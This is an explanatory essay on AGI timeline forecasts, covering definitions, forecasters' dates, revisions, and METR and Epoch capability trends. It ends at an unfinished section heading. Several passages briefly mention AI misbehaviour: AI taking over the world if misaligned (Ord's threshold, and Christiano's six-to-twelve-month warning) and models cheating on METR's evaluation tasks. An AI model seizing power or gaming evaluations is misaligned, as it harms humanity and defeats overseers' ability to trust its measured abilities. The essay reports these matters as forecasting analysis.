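# How soon could artificial general intelligence arrive, how sure can anyone be, and what should be prepared?

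## What does a forecast of AGI actually say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or beats skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. By April 2025, the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted that it would arrive within five years, as Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario of how it might happen. Some researchers expect it decades later.

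The gap matters to anyone planning a slow project such as germline engineering, which means choosing or editing the genome a child starts life with. Its advocates hope it could one day produce people far better equipped to handle powerful AI, but the first of them would need more than twenty years to grow up. Whether to start therefore depends partly on when AGI arrives. Published forecasts are hard to compare because forecasters use "AGI" to mean different things, and they (or the people quoting them) often reduce a wide range of possible dates to a single year.

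### How developers make current systems

The leading AI systems of 2026 are large language models, programs with an enormous number of adjustable settings. In pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next word in a vast body of mostly human writing, and an algorithm adjusts the settings after each guess to make good guesses more likely. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, said in a 2025 debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, that pretraining alone can at best reproduce the kinds of thing humans write a lot of, which is why developers add reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model tries things and training strengthens whatever scored well.

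At first the scores came from a second model trained to imitate people's judgements of which answers were better. That raised the limit on performance to whatever humans can recognise as good. Since 2024 developers have also relied on reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which uses tasks such as mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. The model writes out long chains of reasoning, and training favours those that end in correct answers. No human has to write or judge the reasoning. But this training acts directly only on checkable tasks, and it helps with other tasks only if what the model learns carries over.

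All of this takes computing power, since developers need it to build bigger models, train them longer and let them reason longer before answering. Developers also turn a model into an agent by adding software that gives it tools and lets it work through many steps alone. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts pretraining, reinforcement learning, computing power at the time of use and agent software as the four drivers of progress, and finds that all four have kept working so far.

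### Four things people call AGI, or nearly

One definition of AGI comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and practised forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's latest AGI forecasts. Another definition comes from the group behind *AI 2027*, which set out its milestones in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The philosopher Toby Ord prefers to forecast "transformative AI", which is defined by its effects on the world. Benson-Tilsen, who wants more work on projects that would produce results in twenty or fifty years, gives a more demanding account of general intelligence in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*.

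| Threshold | What the AI must do | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, as the Forecasting Research Institute put it to LEAP | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional (at 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | On the market, and costing at most five times the equivalent human labour |
| Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), from the AI Futures Project | Be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | In the testable version, able to automate 95% of US remote jobs after three months' preparation with a large technology company's resources |
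| Transformative AI, from Ord | Be powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned (that is, if it pursued goals its makers did not intend), and be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | None about particular jobs |
| AGI, from Benson-Tilsen | Work out how to work things out, improve its own means of doing so, and use what it learns to reshape the world as humanity has | It must originate ideas for itself, where copying them would not count |

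The differences are larger than they look. A system that a company keeps for its own use fails LEAP's definition however capable it is, and so does one that costs six times as much as a person. The panelists were also forecasting the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that a system meeting the definition exists, which is slightly different from the year it arrives. A footnote to the same results describes the bar as beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and a panelist with that in mind could reasonably have named a later year.

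TED-AI requires a system to match the top experts in every field at once. Keep the Future Human's essay *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, which uses a very similar definition, says that no human has this kind of intelligence and compares it to a large collection of top experts working together. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Someone could consistently believe that machines will meet the 2025 definition this year and reach TED-AI in the 2040s.

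The wording of a question can by itself change a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so much of that 69-year gap must come from how people interpret the question.

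A present-day model may meet one definition of AGI while falling far short of another. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, cited preliminary results that put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. On those results, Opus 5 would qualify as AGI if the term meant choosing experiments as well as an expert does, on tasks with checkable answers. But the update also gave Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimate that AI was speeding up programmers at leading companies by about 2 times, compared with 20 times for a milestone well short of TED-AI.

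Suppose, generously, that Opus 5 were cheap and as good as a strong professional at nearly every office task. It would meet LEAP's definition, but it would not be a TED-AI if the best mathematicians and lawyers were still better. It also would not satisfy Benson-Tilsen if its skill didn't extend beyond its training data. For Benson-Tilsen, the whole question is whether it can gain ideas "originarily", as a child gains the idea of a chair before learning the word. Ord's threshold depends on what happens in the world, and requires progress to double in speed across all of science and technology. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from an outside evaluation that AI is making Anthropic's AI progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, but that figure covers only one company working on one technology.

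A system could also meet Ord's threshold without meeting the others. Benson-Tilsen imagines a fairly narrow AI that only searches arrangements of atoms until it finds a way to manufacture things with atomic precision. Such an AI could threaten humanity's existence even though it couldn't do an accountant's job.

Ord thinks the term "AGI" is useful despite being so vague. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, with the peak rising above it. Hikers climbing through the cloud can't name the step at which they enter or leave it, because the mist thickens and thins gradually. But they are clearly inside it at some point and clearly above it later, and it makes sense for them to plan for both, with ropes for the poor visibility and cameras for the view. Being above the cloud corresponds to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans). The idea of the cloud is most useful for planning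 the route from the ground and least useful in the mist, where Ord thinks AI may already be.

Some of Ord's readers objected that his own threshold is no sharper, since it's unclear how anyone would establish that an AI "could take over". Ord accepts the point but thinks a crisp definition is less useful than it seems. Someone who forecasts when 99% of remote jobs will be automated must still worry about the last 1%, some of which may stay human for legal or personal reasons, and work out how that date relates to the one that matters, when preparations have to be finished. Ord's view seems right for planning, but LEAP's cumbersome definition, with a panel to judge whether it has been met, has a real advantage for scoring forecasts afterwards.

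### One forecast, many years

Even with a definition fixed, a forecast of AGI (a "timeline") is a spread of probability over years. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. The mode is the single most likely year of arrival. An 80% interval runs from the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of having arrived to the year by which it has a 90% chance.

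A forecast is often easiest to understand through its hazard rate, which is the chance that AGI arrives in the coming year, given that it has not arrived yet. Suppose the hazard rate is 5% every year. The chance of still having no AGI after *n* years is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 51% after thirteen years and 49% after fourteen, so the median is about 14 years away. The mean wait, *m*, is longer because of the long tail of late arrivals. One year must pass in any case, and there is a 95% chance that AGI has still not arrived by then and the expected remaining wait is again *m*. So *m* = 1 + 0.95*m*, which gives a mean of 20 years. The 80% interval runs from about 2 years to about 45.

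The mode, or single most likely year for AGI to arrive, is next year. This forecaster gives next year a 5% chance, the year after 5% of the remaining 95%, and each later year a smaller chance. But next year has a 95% chance of passing without AGI.

Many readers took the title of *AI 2027* as a prediction for that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 was the single year they had considered most likely at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

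Under the constant-hazard forecast, if ten years pass without AGI and the forecaster still gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving each year, the median is again 14 years away. A consistent forecaster can therefore keep predicting later dates, although a receding date is sometimes an excuse.

Real forecasters rarely hold the hazard constant. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085 for the automated coder, an AI good enough to replace a leading lab's entire programming staff. These imply a yearly hazard of roughly 7% up to mid-2027, 11% over the next five years and 3% after that. In effect, Lifland was saying that present methods will probably either produce an automated coder fairly soon or meet a serious obstacle. He has since moved to earlier dates. Quoting only the median, 2032, would hide both the chance that it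 arrives within a few years and the chance that it takes decades longer.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 20% chance each, about a fifth of them occur. AGI will arrive once at most, so nobody can check calibration on it directly, and people are usually scored on nearer questions instead. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster grades ten of their own predictions for the year five months early. This is a good habit, but ten predictions are far too few to establish whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Skill at predicting next year's software also may not extend to a date two decades off.

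### What a forecast assumes

Some forecasts are conditional, such as LEAP's expert median of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked experts for the chance that the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100 (the median expert gave 80%), and then for the year, assuming that it does. Half of 80% is 40%, so the two answers together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% later, around 2057 if one draws a straight line between the published percentiles.

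More often the condition is about what people choose to do. Governments might restrict the training of new models, or companies might agree to slow down. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project was unclear about whether its dates allowed for such choices. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed the opposite. That month it decided to forecast what happens if work goes as fast as is technically feasible, which its members consider more informative than guessing the odds of various slowdowns. The November update also assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

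A forecast of that kind estimates when people could build AGI if they made every effort to do so. If governments halted the largest training runs next spring, a missed date would not make the forecast wrong, because it assumed that effort would continue. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to the latest forecasts, that collective action to pace or pause development would make the timelines longer.

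Someone deciding whether to begin a twenty-year project needs to know the chance that AGI will have arrived by a given year, allowing for slowdowns. AGI can't be developed before it is technically feasible, so a forecast that assumes full-speed development gives an upper limit on that chance. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by some year at full speed, and separately gives a one-in-four chance of a slowdown long enough to push arrival past that year, the unconditional chance is three quarters of 60%, or 45%. LEAP's panelists had to allow for politics, price, a public release and their fellow panelists' reluctance to change their minds. The AI Futures Project's forecasters set all of that aside, so the two groups' dates would still differ somewhat even if they agreed completely about the technology.

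## What dates do forecasters now give?

At the end of 2026, published forecasts of AGI range from 2027 to the second half of this century. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project and the heads of AI companies, and the latest come from large surveys of experts.

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought from early 2026, Ord gives his own forecast and collects many others, including those of Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and of the researchers who answered a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts. Through 2025, the careers charity 80,000 Hours followed the AGI forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who enters one. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave his latest dates in October 2026, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

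| Forecaster and date | What has to arrive | Central date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI, assuming no deliberate slowdown | Around the end of 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Hassabis in Kanchwala, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | A window with no probabilities attached |
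| LEAP experts, Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Agreement by most of the panel that AGI is on the market | 2050, if it happens before 2100 (80% chance) | On the same condition, 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |
| Ord in Forethought, early 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
| Metaculus in 80,000 Hours, January 2026 | Public announcement of the first general AI system | November 2033 | Very broad, with a long tail of late dates |
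| Amodei in Forethought, January–February 2025 | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | "Almost certainly" by 2030 |
| AI Impacts survey in Forethought, 2023 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | 80% interval running from years to centuries |

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The LEAP panel, Ord and the Metaculus users gave the dates above before then, but the AI Futures Project has since revised its forecast, largely because of METR's estimate. Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. By this they mean that a leading company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers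 working without AI. Before the revision Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The November forecast warrants a little caution. METR's estimate was rough, and its staff thought the true figure could easily lie anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, a speed-up as large as the one the team inferred had less than a 4% chance, so the measurement may be wrong. But the team also extended two trends in Anthropic's figures. The trend in how much more work its staff say they get done with AI pointed to mid-2028, and the trend in how much of its research AI carries out pointed to late 2027. The forecast therefore doesn't depend on METR alone, although both trends rely on what Anthropic reports about itself.

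Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel this month that AIs could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause, as Mowshowitz reported. The table omits this warning because it concerns losing control of AI and gives no date for AGI. An AI might seize power while still worse than experts at many jobs, and AGI might arrive without any takeover. Patel himself now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz notes that many sceptics remain.

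### What LEAP's answers imply

LEAP's dates need some arithmetic before anyone can compare them with the rest, because they assume that the panel recognises AGI before 2100. Multiplying each probability by the 80% chance of that removes the assumption:

- by 2039: 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.50 × 0.8 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.75 × 0.8 = 60%
- not before 2100: 20%

The results are approximate, because the 80% and the years are medians of separate answers. The experts most confident that AGI will come this century may also expect it soonest.

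If we spread the probability evenly within each period, the hazard rate is about 1.6% a year until the end of 2039, 2.6% a year from then to 2065, and 2% a year for the rest of the century. This is close to the constant-hazard forecast with a low hazard rate. Unlike the AI Futures Project's forecasters, the median expert evidently doesn't see the next few years as an unusually likely time for AGI to arrive.

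Under the same even spread, LEAP's forecast implies a chance of less than 3% by the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project gives 35–65% by then for a milestone that is, if anything, harder. Politics, price and panelists who are slow to update could explain a lag of a few years between the two, but LEAP's implied chance is still only about 7% by the end of 2030. Most of the gap must therefore come from disagreement about the technology or from evidence that appeared after the survey closed in May.

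LEAP's superforecasters, who have strong records of forecasting many kinds of events, gave forecasts close to the experts'. They also put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, with a median date of 2047 if it arrives.

### How wording moves the answers

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the date for machines doing every task is 69 years earlier than the date for machines being able to take over every occupation. That gap is three times the difference between the AI Futures Project's central date and LEAP's. Some people think part of the gap is real because a job may involve more than its separate tasks, but it's hard to see how the extra part could take seven decades.

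A possible explanation is that people asked about "tasks" picture typical ones, while people asked about "all occupations" picture the hardest job they can think of. If so, both medians reflect quick answers to unfamiliar questions rather than considered views about AGI, and surveys of this kind are better evidence that researchers are unsure than of when AGI will arrive.

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists which of three scenarios, for slow, moderate and rapid progress, would best match AI at the end of 2030. One objection from critics was that the "slow" scenario still included a lot of progress. In it, AI could handle about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, do well-defined tasks of up to an hour as well as a competent assistant, and make coffee in some homes. Panelists who expected less had no lower option. A researcher on the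 project replied that the question asked for the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. That is true, but calling such a future "slow" may still have led people to expect more progress.

The other objection, that the institute had misreported its results as probabilities, was plainly right. The institute had asked what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each scenario. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. But an expected share doesn't show how likely an outcome is. For example, someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think victory almost certain. In December 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario. The 2026 AGI question asked directly for a probability, so the mistake doesn't affect the figures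 above.

The format in which people express a probability also affects their estimates, at least when the probability is small. In a 2023 survey by the same institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times smaller, when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike. Forecasts of AGI involve larger probabilities and probably depend less on the format, but a different format could plausibly double or halve an estimate such as a 7% chance by 2030.

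### How the dates have moved since 2020

Forecasts moved much earlier between 2020 and 2024, later during 2025, and sharply earlier again in 2026. According to Forethought, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about 50 years away to about five years away over a five-year period. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives a more detailed record of two individuals' forecasts up to January 2026. The last row of the table adds the shift of about a year and a half that the group announced in April.

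| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | No record |
| November 2020 | 2030 | No record |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

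The early entries are rough. For example, Kokotajlo's figure for November 2020 was the year by which he gave a 50% chance of a "point of no return". But it is clear enough that the dates moved earlier, partly because AI progressed faster than forecasters expected. In July 2022, Lifland moved his date from 2060 to 2050 after he and other forecasters badly underestimated AI's progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

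Forecasts lengthened in 2025 after a burst of excitement about the first "reasoning models", which were trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Many people in the industry had hoped that training on mathematics and code would make the models better at everything else. According to 80,000 Hours, the models became much better at mathematics and code but still couldn't reliably book a flight. Analysts also worked out that more than two thirds of the improvement came from giving the models more time to reason. Developers could go from no reasoning time to a minute of it quite cheaply, but the world didn't have enough chips for another increase of that size. During 2025 the Metaculus date moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Lifland's date moved four years later between April and November, partly because he and his colleagues found errors in their model.

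Then, in early 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released new models that were far better at long programming jobs, and people started paying a great deal to use them. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount, to mid-2030. The group's August update changed little. Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028 in an interview recorded in July (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), and it was the same when he testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). The METR report and the move to 2027 came six weeks later.

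Medians can exaggerate changes of mind, so it helps to follow one probability instead. In early 2026 Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance of TED-AI before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029. Ten months later, in November, his team gave 35–65% for a date a year earlier. This large change took Kokotajlo roughly back to the year he had named in 2024. But his 80% interval in early 2026 ran from 2027 to beyond 2050, so his median stayed within the range he already considered credible, both when his timelines lengthened and when they shortened.

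80,000 Hours thought in February 2026 that sentiment had swung too far in both directions, and that these swings were larger than any change in the pace of the technology. The much broader LEAP panel seems to have changed its views less sharply. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panelists twice, nine months apart, how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

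Meanwhile, forecasters who expect AGI late have moved their dates earlier. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who have long doubted that AGI is near, used to think an AI able to replace a human worker was decades away, but by January 2026 they put it about ten years away. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, earlier than he forecast in 2023.

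### How far to trust company leaders

Company leaders know about unreleased models, research results and spending plans that outsiders can only guess at. They also raise money and recruit staff on the promise of AGI, so predicting an early date helps them whether or not the prediction is right.

A made-up example shows how much such a statement should change an outsider's estimate. Suppose a chief executive would announce AGI within three years with 90% probability if the company were on course for it, and with 60% probability if it were not. An outsider who initially saw a 20% chance that the company was on course should multiply the odds of 1 to 4 by 90/60, which gives 3 to 8 and raises the probability only to about 27%. If the executive declined to make the announcement, the odds would shrink by a factor of four (10% against 40%), and the probability would fall from 20% to about 6%.

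The AI Futures Project similarly gives little weight to company researchers who predict that AI will soon automate AI research, since many other researchers disagree. But if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, the project would see that as a good reason to doubt one. By the same logic, most keynote speeches are weaker evidence than the remark of a senior AI company employee who told 80,000 Hours that the events of 2025 had pushed their own forecast later.

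In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the estimated speed-up in coding from AI rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. Staff probably overestimate the speed-up, as the AI Futures Project accepts, but if they exaggerate it by the same factor each time, the growth between surveys is still informative. The comparison is less reliable because the two surveys averaged the answers differently and the first covered only heavy users of the company's coding agent.

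The leaders' own forecasts are harder to use because they are imprecise. In early 2025 Hassabis said AGI was probably three to five years away, which meant 2028 to 2030. He gave three to five years again in 2026, which moved the dates later. Then in October 2026 he said two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029, and added that he was "updating nearer and nearer". That range is narrower than his 2025 one but falls within it. Amodei's forecast will be tested sooner, since the first of the two years he gave is almost over. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.

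People outside the companies have motives too. Kokotajlo left OpenAI partly because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and he now campaigns for slower development, a cause that early dates make more urgent. Academics may lean toward later dates, because an expert who names a year looks foolish if it passes without AGI. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to take up the subject, which creates a selection effect. In 2021 Lifland discounted the forecasts of people working on AI and AI safety for that reason, and his median was 2060. He has since made it about thirty years earlier, mostly because AI kept improving faster than he had expected.

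## Why do measured trends suggest AGI within a few years?

The simplest argument for AGI within a few years is that AI will keep improving as quickly as it has so far. The computing power available for AI roughly triples each year, and the measured abilities of the best models have risen with it. In 2019 the best language models could complete software tasks that take a person a few seconds. By late 2026 the best could finish tasks that take a working week. If this growth continues for a few more years, the best models will complete projects that take an expert a year.

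The measured trends can lead to AGI only if the growth lasts, which depends mostly on money and chips, and if the tests measure something close to what AGI needs. The second condition is harder to judge because the tests mostly cover work that a computer can mark.

### How METR measures time horizons

Long trends are difficult to measure with ordinary AI tests, because models soon answer nearly every question correctly and someone has to write a harder test with a new scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) avoids this problem by rating each task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, so a ten-second task and a ten-hour task fit on the same scale. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The model itself is usually several times faster.

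The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained, come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have goals that a program can check. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.

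METR runs each model six times on every task, looks for runs in which the model cheated, and fits a curve to the results. On that curve, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

P = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted at the time. Those two figures make *k* about 0.8. The same curve would put GPT-5's 90% horizon at nine minutes and its 99% horizon at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because a few broken tasks would throw them off, so the half-minute figure is only a rough sign of how much reliability costs.

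At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success also varies widely from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, sometimes on another third, and never on the rest. Retries would help with the middle group, but a person would still have to do the tasks it always fails.

### Where the line leads

From 2019 to early 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) estimated that the doubling time fell to around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Ajeya Cotra had predicted that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reports that within weeks of that prediction, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, up from five hours for a model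 released two and a half months earlier.

By May 2026 the best models were too capable for METR to measure well with its existing tasks. METR warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long. On 20 November it published results from a harder set of tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

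A cautious way to extend the trend is to start from the 80% horizon, which METR put at 3 hours 6 minutes for the best model in May. This horizon requires more reliability, and three hours was well within the range that the old tasks could measure. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 54 times as long, so reaching it would take 5.75 doublings. A year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long, and would take 9.33 doublings.

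| Doubling time | 80% success on month-long tasks | 80% success on year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (METR's November figure) | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| 4 months | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| 7 months (the trend from 2019 to early 2025) | September 2029 | October 2031 |

So even the slower trend reaches year-long software projects within five years. It is much less clear what an AI with a one-year horizon could do. In April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered the 80% horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one. The difference is only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster pace. A more basic problem, which Lifland and colleagues acknowledge, is that perhaps no finite horizon would be enough.

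Forecasters disagree about whether the length of the tasks AI can complete will keep doubling at a steady rate. Some expect each doubling to take less time than the last, perhaps because an AI that can manage a five-year project has most of the skills it needs for a ten-year one. METR compared several curves with its data up to March 2025 and found that steady doubling fitted far better than a curve that reaches infinity at some date. But the doublings have become faster since then, so the question is still open.

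### How much the flaws in the measure matter

METR's time horizons are easy to misread, and critics have found plenty of flaws in them, but many of these flaws would delay the projected dates by surprisingly little. If the true horizon is shorter than the measured one by a constant factor *c*, the trend reaches any given length log<sub>2</sub> *c* doublings later. A tenfold error adds 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven.

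METR's human timings come from paid professionals who have never seen the code before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an 80,000 Hours episode recorded in July, Wiblin suggests that someone who knew the software well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. On the arithmetic above, that would delay the date for year-long tasks from mid-2029 to mid-2030 or, on the slower trend, from late 2031 to late 2033.

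A company that wanted to dismiss its programmers would need much better than 80% success, which would take longer to reach. If GPT-5's fitted curve is a fair guide, going from 80% to 99% on tasks of the same length takes almost six doublings of the time horizon, or about two years at the faster pace. METR expects the horizon at high reliability to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons. That seems reasonable given how closely those two trends agree, but nobody has measured it.

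Estimates of how long tasks take humans are less reliable for longer tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and most of the times in the November set are also estimates. Small statistical decisions have also started to affect the results. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

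In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28–47%, because the tasks are harder than the successful times imply. But none of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out a bias that would arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people.

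Fithian (2026) found a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical check using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for an AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend therefore overstated progress while the best models were crossing the range from 2 to 30 minutes. This can't explain the recent pace, because OpenAI's o3 was already at about 110 minutes in spring 2025 and the doublings have come faster since.

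The most serious doubt is whether the measured tasks represent other kinds of work. METR's tasks are unusually clean, and coding is probably what AI does best, because it provides plentiful, quick feedback for training. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, such as driving and operating a computer, but at very different levels. METR expects horizons across all paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's time horizon for some important skill is a thousandth of its horizon for coding but doubles just as fast, it is about ten doublings behind, which is a little over three years at the faster pace and almost six at the slower one.

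All of this depends on the gap staying constant, but Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is growing. Naam calculates 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, using figures the companies published on the tasks their staff give to AI. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A constant 41-fold gap would delay the dates by less than two years at the faster pace, but Naam finds that the gap has roughly tripled since June.

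Part of that widening may come from how Naam made the comparison. METR hadn't measured the newest models when Naam's figures begin, so Naam compares the companies' data with horizons converted from scores on another index. The conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the start of September, while a four-month doubling from May would give about six hours. Naam's critics also said that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If a quarter of them were, no model could reach 80% success.

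Still, OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on its employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones. METR's new set also includes a few tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a test for METR to use on AI models. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The extrapolated dates are therefore best read as estimates of when AI could complete long, well-specified software projects. Whether AGI follows soon after depends on how fast AI improves at messier work.

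### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second trend covers more than software. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index combines about 40 tests from many fields into one score, so researchers can compare old and new models even if they took few of the same tests. Wiblin says he would choose this number if he could look at only one. The index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and has risen two to three times as fast since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Other ways of analysing the data give a smaller acceleration, but Wiblin knows of none in which progress had slowed by late 2025.

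GPT-6 Astra led the index when it was released in September 2026, with 166 points to Claude Fable 5.1's 164. Its lead came from mathematics. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Fable 5.1 was ahead on software, 167 to 164. Newer models from both companies have since taken the top two places.

METR also used the index to estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's baseline is the period from March 2024 to October 2025, most of which came after the first acceleration, so if METR is right, Anthropic has sped up twice. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October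 2026* (2026).

The index is good evidence that progress hasn't been confined to coding, but it can't be used to date AGI's arrival, because no score on it corresponds to AGI. It also has the same limits as the tests it combines. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two highest-scoring models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

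### Why the trends have held so far

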